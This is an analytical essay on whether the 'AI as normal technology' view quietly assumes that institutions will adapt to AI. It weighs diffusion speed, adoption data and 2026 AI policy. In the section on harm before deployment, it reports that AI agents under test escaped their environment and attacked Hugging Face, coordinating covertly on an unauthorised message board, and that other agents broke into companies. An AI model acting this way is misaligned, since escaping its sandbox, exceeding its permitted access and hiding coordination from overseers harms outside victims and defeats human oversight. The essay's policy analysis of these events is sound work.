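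Ding's findings fit David and Wright's comparison of British and American schooling. They also count against any general law that societies adapt, because he studies the difference between societies that adapted well and those that didn't. He treats adapting to use a technology as achievable because a country can build skill infrastructure. For AI, he advises training a broad base of engineers instead of concentrating on a few elite researchers.

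Ding, however, measures success by a country's economic power relative to its rivals, and we can learn little from that about its courts, its regulators or its workers' wages. A country might win the contest he describes and still govern AI badly. His cases are also few, because great powers rarely rise, so they are more useful for comparing countries than for predicting how any one of them will do.

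### Perez's recurring sequence

Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology, comes closest to proposing a law of history. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s: early mechanised industry, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. Each took roughly half a century to spread through the economy, and she finds that all five followed the same sequence.

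During the first half, which she calls installation, investors pour money into the new industries. Older industries and the people in them suffer, inequality grows, and the excitement usually ends in a financial crash. At the turning point that follows, governments and other institutions reorganise. If this goes well, deployment begins, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy in what people later remember as a golden age.

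Perez treats the bubble and the crash as regular results of how finance behaves, but she says the turning point depends on politics. Her theory therefore does not guarantee that reforms and prosperity will follow the upheaval, though a short summary can make it look like the guarantee that critics have in mind. She says the state must restrain finance so that money goes into production instead of speculation, give investors a clear direction, and spread incomes widely enough for people to buy what the new industries can make. After the Second World War, Western governments did this with public spending, welfare states, recognition for trade unions and support for suburban housing. For the present revolution, she recommends environmentally sustainable growth as the direction, encouraged by moving taxes from labour to energy and materials.

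Her dates support this reading. She has the turning point after the British railway mania lasting only from 1848 to 1850, and the one after the crash of 1929 lasting until 1943 in the United States. Those fourteen years included mass unemployment and the start of a world war. If reform can take two years or fourteen, people living through the wait have very little assurance, even if reform always comes in the end.

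Perez also has only five cases, and the fifth is unfinished. In 2002 she dated the start of its turning point to the 2001 collapse of internet shares. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she argues that AI belongs to the information technology revolution and does not begin a sixth. If she is right, AI has arrived late in a revolution whose golden age should have begun years ago. She blames governments for the delay because they have not yet given the technology a direction or brought finance under control.

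## Does the speed-limit argument contain a hidden guarantee?

Narayanan and Kapoor never write that institutions are certain to adapt to AI, but their premises might still imply it. The speed-limit argument is the most likely source of that implication. If AI's effects can never arrive faster than institutions change, then institutions can never fall behind, and critics would be right that the argument guarantees adaptation.

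### The argument step by step

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI affects society only when people deploy it and its use spreads.
2. Its use cannot spread faster than people and institutions adapt.
3. Therefore AI's effects cannot outrun adaptation.

The premise about deployment comes from the 2025 guide, where Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact". They write that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so everyone along the chain has some influence over the result. Suppose a company trains a model that can predict which tenants will fall behind on their rent. Before anyone can lose a home because of the model, a software firm has to build a product around it, a letting agency has to buy the product, and the agency's staff have to act on its scores. A rejected tenant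 may then go to court. Any of these people could change the outcome, however capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we need not "fret as much" about how quickly capabilities develop.

Leverage is only an opportunity to act, though, and everyone in a long chain can rely on someone else to do it. The agency may assume that the software firm has checked the product for bias, while the firm assumes that the agency will review the scores.

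The premise about speed comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, where they call diffusion "inherently limited" by how fast individuals, organisations and institutions can adapt. Narayanan shortens this to "Adoption happens at human speed" in his World Bank slides. A sympathetic O'Reilly article also credits them with the view that the speed of adoption, not of innovation, determines the pace of technological change.

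"Inherently" suggests a law of nature, but the support for the premise is mostly historical, because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. The premise could also be true by definition. If diffusion includes the organisational and legal changes that a technology requires, it can't be complete before those changes are. This makes the premise safe but gives no information about how long anything takes. It also covers only the changes that people need in order to use the technology. For example, a letting agency can use its software without an appeals process for rejected tenants.

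The conclusion is harder to find in print. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post about a piece by the trading firm Citadel Securities, comes fairly close. It summarises the firm's view that slow diffusion and institutional bottlenecks "will prevent an AI-powered growth explosion and rapid displacement". This guarantees only that change will be slow, so someone could accept it and still expect workers to lose their jobs gradually and get little help.

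### Two meanings of "adapt"

The argument is valid only if "adapt" means the same thing throughout. The premise about speed is mostly about adapting in order to use AI, but a reader who finds the conclusion reassuring probably takes it to be about adapting in order to govern it.

An insurer that wants AI to decide claims has to digitise its files, retrain its staff and find out by experiment which cases the system gets wrong. This might take five years, so the premise about speed is true here. But after those five years, a customer whose claim the system refuses may have no more right to an explanation than before. The delay gives the regulator time to act without ensuring that it does.

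The argument has a gap. Let *U* be the extent of AI use at a given time, *A* the extent of use that organisations have learned to profit from, and *G* the extent that laws and regulators can keep acceptably safe. The premise about speed is that *U* ≤ *A*, and the reassuring conclusion is that *U* ≤ *G*. To get from one to the other, we need a further premise, that *G* is always at least as large as *A*. Governance would always have to keep up with organisations' ability to profit from AI, and it did not keep up in this way with social media. Assuming this premise means assuming the successful adaptation that critics accuse the optimists of taking for granted.

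In some sectors, the further premise is nearly true because a single decision controls both kinds of adaptation. For example, if a medical device needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, hospitals can't start using it until the agency has acted. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the agency's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act as examples of how regulation enforces speed limits in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Their argument comes closest to supplying a guarantee in these sectors. But a regulator can approve a faulty device, and the speed limit depends partly on laws that a legislature can repeal because they slow adoption.

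Much of the evidence that diffusion is slow also gives reason to doubt that regulators will act in time, because it shows that institutions are slow, and regulators are institutions too. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new system gives its regulator ten years to prepare, but the regulator may have the same tight budgets and old computers, which would make it less likely to use that time.

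Narayanan and Kapoor write in their original essay that regulation already moves too slowly, whether or not AI starts to spread faster. They call this the pacing problem and recommend resilience partly as a way to reduce it. If they believed that AI's effects could never outpace governance, they could not consistently call slow regulation a problem. So they accept a version of each premise but reject the conclusion that would amount to a guarantee.

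### A worked example with invented numbers

Slow diffusion can help institutions without guaranteeing that they keep up. In a hypothetical country, another 5% of firms start using AI in some risky way each year, such as choosing which workers to dismiss. Legislators do nothing for three years, and then their rules bring another 4% of firms under effective oversight each year. After ten years, half of all firms use AI in a risky way and the rules cover 28%, a gap of 22 percentage points.

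Suppose instead that risky use grows twice as fast, by 10 points a year. It reaches 50% in year five, when legislators have been adding rules for only two years and have covered 8% of firms, which leaves a gap of 42 points. At the same level of risky use, slower growth nearly halves the gap but doesn't close it.

| Invented case | Firms with risky uses | Firms covered by rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
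| Slow growth, year 10 | 50% | 28% | 22 points |
| Fast growth, year 5 | 50% | 8% | 42 points |
| Fast growth that stops at 50%, year 10 | 50% | 28% | 22 points |

More generally, if risky use grows by *g* points a year, the gap in any year *t* from the third onwards is *gt* − 4(*t* − 3). The gap keeps widening if *g* is more than 4. Even in the slow case it widens by a point a year, so waiting alone would not close it. The rules catch up only if risky use grows more slowly than they do. At 3 points a year, for example, they would catch up in year twelve.

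The table's last row shows what happens if risky use grows quickly but stops at 50%. By year ten, the rules have caught up as far as they have in the slow case, and just as many workers are unprotected. But before then, slow growth spared many workers from years of unregulated dismissals. If we count one "point-year" for each 1% of firms that operate without oversight for a year, the gap over the whole decade adds up to 152 point-years in the slow case and 277 in the fast case.

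The example assumes that legislators start after three years however fast AI spreads, which may not be true. They might act sooner if rapid growth alarmed them, or ignore the problem if growth were slow. If slow growth reassured them enough to wait six years instead of three, the rules would cover only 16% of firms by year ten and the gap would be 34 points, so some of the benefit of slow diffusion would be lost.

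### What the extra time buys

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer the charge of a hidden guarantee by saying that slowness gives people time to act. They open the first part of their original essay by asking whether AI progress will be gradual, "allowing people and institutions to adapt", or will come in jumps that cause massive disruption. "Allowing" implies that people and institutions could adapt, without implying that they will.

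A weaker argument fits this wording better. AI's effects arise mostly through diffusion, and diffusion is gradual, so people have more chances to notice and correct problems than they would if the effects arrived all at once. This argument doesn't use "adapt" in two senses, and it supports the claim that adaptation is achievable. It doesn't establish that adaptation is likely, because that would also require evidence of how often institutions use the time they have, and neither premise provides it.

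*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, supports the modest reading. It reduces their case to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies, and a choice to resist the temptation to remove people from decisions and neglect other safety measures. People might choose differently, so the forecast isn't guaranteed. The analysis also describes the limits on the speed of change as natural, but adds that sensible policies can strengthen them.

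The advice not to "fret as much" about capabilities is also a comparison rather than a guarantee. Narayanan and Kapoor go on to say that efforts should focus more on the deployment stage, which could be good advice even if present efforts there are inadequate. But it depends on somebody being willing to use the leverage. If a government had shown that it could not pass a rule about AI in ten years, its citizens would have good reason to worry about the next model's capabilities, since slowing development might be their only remaining option.

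### Harm that does not wait for diffusion

The premise about deployment has exceptions too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. In 2026, harm also came from AI systems that their developers were still testing.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation* reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and broken into companies from internal environments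 that were supposed to be secure.

The attack on Hugging Face didn't require it to adopt these agents, or any customer to reorganise around them. The incidents therefore contradict the guide's statement that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. A few attacks during testing are compatible with the original essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment. But they do defeat any argument that assumes risks arise only from deployment.

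A defender could reply that a test becomes a deployment once the system can reach other people's computers. That would keep the premise about deployment true, but this kind of deployment needs no buyers, retrained staff or new laws, so the premise about speed would no longer apply to it.

A better reply is that people still have leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to the system. A developer can restrict what its agents can reach during a test, and outsiders can demand evidence that it has done so. The reply seems right, but it requires safety work during development, which the guide treats as less urgent. It also makes the speed of capability development matter more, because a less capable system would have been less likely to get out.

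Developers are also among the first to use what they build. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to the original essay, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that the most important adopters will be AI laboratories, governments and the military, and that laboratories face almost none of the usual barriers to diffusion. Regulators largely leave them alone, their staff are already skilled at using AI, and nothing stops them from using a new model immediately. If AI's largest effects come from laboratories using it to build better AI, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers will do little to delay them.

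Narayanan and Kapoor answer that obstacles outside the laboratory would remain, however good its models became. Those obstacles limit what a laboratory could achieve in medicine or manufacturing, where it needs other people's cooperation. The argument is less convincing for cyberattacks, because the July incident involved an outside company that had not agreed to take part. It is even less convincing for military use, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their analysis.

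### When deployment is instant

Slow deployment once helped keep diffusion slow. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor recall how people began using the internet in the 1990s. Personal computers were expensive, so many people first tried the internet at work or at a friend's house and had some practice by the time they could afford their own connection. That connection was slow and there were few websites, so they used it sparingly at first and learned to use it safely as prices fell and more material appeared.

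AI companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people as soon as it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has removed a buffer that earlier users had. They first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, and they say in the guide that this was a mistake. They still think the loss of the buffer has "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but no more than that, because "deployment is not diffusion". People have access to a new tool long before they work out what to do with it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

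This is a good answer to the question of how soon AI will raise productivity, which depends on how much work people do with it. It is less reassuring about harm. One per cent of 500 million users is five million people, so a new feature that was dangerous for a small minority could endanger a very large number of people before the average user had tried it.

Instant deployment matters most for products that people can use without changing anything else. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but a lonely teenager only has to open an app to talk to an AI companion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, including "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. Those effects appeared without any firm having to spend years redesigning its work. Because people can start using companions almost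 immediately, regulators have hardly any time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such surprises that institutions will have to "react nimbly" to effects they can't foresee. But in the same guide they describe public institutions as sclerotic, so they have reason to think many can't meet this requirement at present. This is consistent with their call for resilience, but it would be strange to write if they thought the pace of diffusion guaranteed successful governance.

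### How fast is AI spreading?

If diffusion is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think, institutions have less time, as in the fast case of the invented example. The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals that buy expensive prediction tools, when the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions. A doctor can describe a case to a chatbot between appointments, without waiting the months a hospital may take to decide whether to buy a system.

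These figures are hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The studies probably asked different doctors different questions. A doctor who once looked up a drug interaction might count as a user in one survey but not the other. Neither number measures how often a chatbot changed what a doctor did.

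Consumer figures raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that Instagram wasn't much use until a user's friends joined, and that Netflix began with few titles and charged a subscription. ChatGPT then apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. They argue that two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion even to begin. Their reply refutes the comparison, but there is other evidence for fast adoption.

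More recent surveys show that AI has spread much further among individuals than among firms. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, 62% of US adults used generative AI in May. Nearly 90% of these users did so every week, but only about a quarter of them, or roughly one US adult in six, did so every day. Two surveys show use at work rising towards half of workers, while a third shows it falling.

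The best American evidence on firms' use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau. Its working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. That doesn't mean 32% of workers use AI, since a firm counts as a user even if only its marketing department does. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, with between 20% and 23% expecting to use it within six months.

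Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption by firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, from a low base. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the Census Bureau changed its question that November. The Bureau had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function, including tasks such as bookkeeping. Part of the difference between figures from before and after the change therefore comes from the new question, not from growth in adoption.

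Alexander and his colleagues wrote of their adoption figures that "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be." This may prove true in the long run, but firms don't expect it to hold everywhere. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in most of the seven countries surveyed, senior executives forecast a fall in their firms' use of generative AI over the next three years. On balance, only 4% of firms expect to move from using no AI to using some. Executives can be wrong, but the Federal Reserve note gives one case in which American firms predicted their own adoption well, though only six months ahead, which is much easier than three years. About 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did.

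Overall, the data support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most firms are still at an early stage. They give less support to the idea that everyone adopts at a similar, human speed, because individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms, and large firms faster than small ones. None of these surveys measures how far a firm has reorganised its work, which is the part of diffusion that took decades with electricity.

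Narayanan and Kapoor's answer in 2026 relies more on outcomes than on adoption rates. Willison (2026) quotes their essay on software engineers, whose profession has adopted AI quickly and faces few regulatory barriers. They argue that even there, there is enough evidence to reject the claim that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities pass some threshold, and that most other professions are "likely to be even more cushioned". If so, fast adoption doesn't have to cause fast disruption. But that cushion would protect workers' jobs, not a bank's customers if engineers used AI to write faulty software.

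Whether the average adopter or the most aggressive one matters more depends on the effect. National productivity depends on what millions of workers do, so the careful majority holds it back, but a single reckless firm can do harm by itself. The AI Futures Project reply gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and produced violent abuse for hours before the company took it down. The company soon restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Other companies' caution did not protect the people Grok abused, so a regulator would have been wrong to judge the danger by average adoption.

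## Can a hopeful forecast rest on policies not yet adopted?

Governments can restrain reckless companies when markets don't, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many AI policies for governments to adopt. If AI's effects will be manageable only with these policies, then anyone who forecasts manageable effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is also forecasting that governments will adopt them. If the effects will be manageable either way, the policies are optional, and the forecast comes closer to the guarantee that critics object to.

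A policy can also make a good outcome more likely without being necessary for it. A seat belt makes a driver more likely to survive a crash, though some would survive without one. The dilemma is then a matter of degree, and how much an optimist has to assume about governments can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

### How likely adoption has to be

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% if governments adopt the policies and 30% if they don't. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no such probabilities. If *a* is the chance of adoption, then:

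chance of a good outcome = 0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.6*a*

This is above 50% only if *a* is more than one third. Someone who puts the chance of adoption at one in five gets 42%, so she should expect a bad outcome even though she knows of policies that would probably prevent one.

The threshold depends heavily on what would happen without the policies. The table keeps the 90% figure and varies the other.

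| Chance of a good outcome without the policies | Chance of adoption needed for a better-than-even forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 50% |
| 30% | More than 33% |
| 45% | More than 11% |
| 60% | None |

In the last row, the optimist's forecast doesn't depend on governments doing anything new. But it is far from a guarantee, because things go badly four times in ten without the policies. An author can therefore treat the policies as optional without being a determinist.

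Better-than-even odds of a manageable outcome are a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because if the median outcome is manageable, outcomes at least that good have a probability of at least 50%. They don't have to estimate how likely governments are to adopt new policies, but their forecast still requires either a fairly good outlook without those policies or a fair chance that governments will adopt them.

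The formula doesn't distinguish between prediction and advice, which need different evidence. A government that builds early warning systems may also run its hospitals well, so part of the gap between 30% and 90% could come from general competence. A forecaster only needs to know how often good outcomes accompany adoption, but someone who recommends the policies has to show that they cause the improvement. The formula also leaves out timing, so a government that adopts the whole list after a disaster counts as an adopter, even though its policies came too late to prevent it.

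### What Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They want governments to hire more technical experts, fund research on AI risks and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. They also propose early warning systems, mandatory reports when AI causes harm, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They call these policies "no regret" because they would help no matter how AI turns out.

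Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about policies that spread AI capabilities and control over them, such as encouraging open model releases and having several, possibly competing, regulators. These policies would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the policies for now while preparing to change course.

Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds practical defences. Security experts would use AI to look for weaknesses in the systems that run schools, hospitals and power grids, and people who reported faults in such systems could earn rewards, as they already can from many technology companies. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders more carefully. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find where existing safeguards fail.

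Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider every item equally necessary. For accidents, they expect market pressure and existing rules to provide much of the protection, so new policies would mostly improve an outlook they already think is good. But in May 2026 they wrote that addressing AI's cyber risks "requires investment in resilience". So for cyberattacks they accept the first half of the dilemma, since a forecast that hospitals and power grids will cope is also a forecast that somebody will pay to defend them.

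### State and European law

Much of the binding American law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. These requirements cover three items on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

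*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes three new California laws. SB 813 and AB 1405 create systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and SB 947 forbids employers to leave firing and disciplinary decisions to AI alone. The governor also vetoed several bills that unions supported, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI.

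California has now regulated AI companions, which had looked likely to repeat the history of social media. A law signed in September 2026 requires their operators to have crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child safety audits. In the same batch of bills, the state barred platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay and personalised feeds. Legislators dealt with chatbots and feeds together, although feeds had been in wide use for far longer. This is some evidence that they learned from social media, or at least that public anger about one product made them quicker to act on the next.

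New York's RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI safety, takes effect in January 2027. It partly overlaps with California's SB 53, and companies will submit their reports under it to the state's Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* also lists Colorado, Texas and Illinois among the states whose laws will probably continue to set the standard for compliance.

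Virginia's policy is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. According to the law firm Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), the governor ordered a statewide plan to prevent and respond to cyberattacks, another to harden infrastructure, briefings on AI risks at least every three months, and a practice exercise at least once a year. These are forms of early warning and preparation. But the infrastructure plan will protect people only if someone carries it out, and Blank Rome's summary doesn't mention any new money.

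In Europe, much of the law exists, but an important part does not yet apply. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were also due to take effect that month, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

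The EU has continued to prepare for them. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that in October 2026 the EU published the reference for the first harmonised standard under the Act. The standard sets out how providers of high-risk systems should manage quality and monitor products after sale. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. They can therefore start more than a year before the duty binds them. In the formula above, Europe counts as having adopted the policy, although people may have to wait until 2028 for some of its protection.

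### Federal action

The US federal government has mostly asked AI companies to act voluntarily. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document he called "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

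Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing among the policies that both sides of the AI debate support, so the accord is a step toward what they want. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests. The text does acknowledge that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

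*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describes a new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, which promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In October, three federal agencies also published ten practices for handling incidents when companies train or test AI agents, including keeping monitoring systems where the agents can't reach them. This is sensible advice after the attack on Hugging Face, and it suggests that the government has some of the technical expertise that Narayanan and Kapoor list. But the practices are voluntary, and although the Force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, it didn't legally require them to.

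Congress has many bills on these subjects but had passed none of the main ones by the start of December. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of the bill's two main sponsors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other.

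Even if a bill passes, it may not address the problem that prompted it. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would make companies report serious incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents outside "structured testing" and covers systems offered to third parties. The attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Unless Congress changes those definitions, the law might not cover another attack like it.

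The November elections improved the outlook for legislation. Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes. The president, who has opposed binding safety rules, can veto any bill that passes. According to the National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

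### Why governments have neglected resilience

In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call policy responses on resilience "underwhelming". The federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. They mention that members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, but point out that they did so only in a letter.

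These remarks are part of Narayanan and Kapoor's main case. Their page *at a glance*, which collects their most important writing, lists the essay among the works that contain their "overarching framework". The essay contradicts the criticism that they assume competent government.

They blame the way American government works. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and a central body to send warnings and advice quickly to everyone who needs them. Over decades, the United States has accumulated more procedure and more "veto points", places where somebody can stop a decision. A restriction on AI companies is easier because the president can impose it alone, for example under the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry. It also puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying.

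Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience requires only "normal" policymaking, which is less drastic than emergency powers. But they also say that Americans "are not great" at it, so even a modest, sensible policy can be unlikely to be adopted.

Events since May offer a rough test of their explanation. If it is right, the government should find it easier to limit who can obtain powerful AI than to build defences against its misuse. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted AI chips through overseas data centres, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The federal government did nothing comparable for hospitals or schools. This contrast fits, although a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia had also put chip exports in the news. Virginia's plan fits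 too, since the governor could order it alone.

But the explanation leaves out what the people in charge want. Without waiting for Congress, the president could have asked more of the companies that came to the White House in September. Ten days before their visit, he had promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Fewer veto points would not have changed his mind, and they would make it easier for a government with his views to remove existing safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends on governments being willing to act as well as able to.

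### Relying on markets and existing law

Optimists could defend their forecast by resting it less on new policies. Existing laws apply to AI even if they weren't written with it in mind, and officials are beginning to use them without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their security incidents and safeguards, as Lau and colleagues report. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas filed a similar, separate suit.

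The courts have not decided those cases, but another case from October suggests what old laws can do. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under the state's Unfair Practices Act after a jury found that Facebook had made deceptive statements about privacy and other matters. Meta plans to appeal. If the penalty survives, it will show that courts can use general laws to punish a technology company severely, but also that this can take a long time, since Facebook opened in 2004.

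Existing law is weakest where it is hard to trace an injury to a product. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, has proposed treating software and AI as products. It would also let courts presume that a product was defective, unless its maker shows otherwise, when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. This could help with the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor see in social media, but the consultation on the proposals runs until January 2027. An optimist who relies on existing law for this kind of harm may still be relying on a reform that no legislature has passed.

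This defence is strongest for accidents in industries that regulators already supervise, where a good outcome may be likely even without new policies. It is much weaker for misuse. For example, consumer protection law can punish a company for misleading its customers, but it won't restore a hospital's records after a foreign gang has locked them.

### Adopting part of the list

Governments rarely adopt all of a policy list or none of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they adopt everything, a 50% chance that they adopt about half and a 40% chance that they adopt nothing. As before, the chance of a good outcome is 90% with full adoption and 30% with none. If adopting half gives a 70% chance, the overall chance is 56%, even though full adoption is very unlikely. If adopting half gives only a 40% chance, the overall chance falls to 41%. The optimist therefore needs to know which half governments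 will adopt and how much it would achieve by itself.

Measures that produce information can help people outside the jurisdiction that adopted them. For example, Blank Rome reports that Virginia will ask AI companies for the confidential reports they have given to New York's regulator and the European AI Office. If the companies agree, Virginia will get this information without having to pass its own reporting rules. They may refuse, since the request is voluntary, but sharing an existing report takes little effort.

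Cyber defences are harder to share than information. A practice exercise in Virginia doesn't repair a hospital's computers in another state, and attackers can choose the weakest target they find. Partial adoption therefore supports the forecast better for transparency and incident reporting than for cyberattacks, where Narayanan and Kapoor say investment is required. By December 2026, governments had done more about reporting than about funding defences, so their actions matched the remaining danger rather poorly.

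Congress could also take away some of what the states have achieved. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The draft would require safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which are on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, but it would also override some state laws, including SB 53. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise that part. The original FRONTIER Act would likewise have stopped states from imposing new duties in several areas, but the new version, according to an outline, would override only weaker state laws. Someone who only counted federal laws would record either bill's passage as progress, even if it left Californians less protected.

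### Sound advice that governments may ignore

Policies can be worth recommending even if governments will probably reject them. In the first invented example, adoption raises the chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points, however likely adoption is. If a campaign raised the chance of adoption from 10% to 20%, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 36% to 42%. That would be a great achievement for one campaign, but a bad outcome would still be more likely, so even a sound recommendation would not justify a reassuring forecast.

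Narayanan and Kapoor could add that they expect governments that neglect resilience to end up restricting who can obtain powerful models. If those restrictions worked, the outlook without resilience would be better than the invented 30% suggests.

But the optimists can't rely much on such restrictions, because they consider them fragile. They argue that a single technical breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat the restrictions, and that the damage would then be greater in a society that had built no other defences. So on their account, a good outcome on misuse depends heavily on investment that governments have mostly not made. Extending their confidence about accidents and jobs to cyberattacks would require predicting that governments will make this investment, and the optimists don't predict that.

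## Is the social-determinism charge fair or a strawman?

Few published critics of Narayanan and Kapoor, if any, accuse them of "social determinism" in those words. The usual complaint is milder, that their optimism needs institutions to be wiser or fairer than institutions tend to be. The harsher charge could mean any of three things:

- They say that institutions are certain to adapt.
- They treat successful adaptation as the default, and so understate how often it fails.
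- They deny that adaptation is certain, but their conclusions need it to be.

A critic could be wrong about the first and right about the third, so each needs its own test.

### Who makes the charge

The nearest published version of the charge comes at the end of the AI Futures Project reply to the original essay. Scott Alexander and his colleagues write that Narayanan and Kapoor hope for a world with cautious company bosses, plenty of chances to learn from mistakes, and "wise institutions [that] hold lengthy deliberations before adopting AI". Alexander and his colleagues share that hope, but they also want to prepare for a world in which most of a profession can adopt AI within a year while its institutions barely notice.

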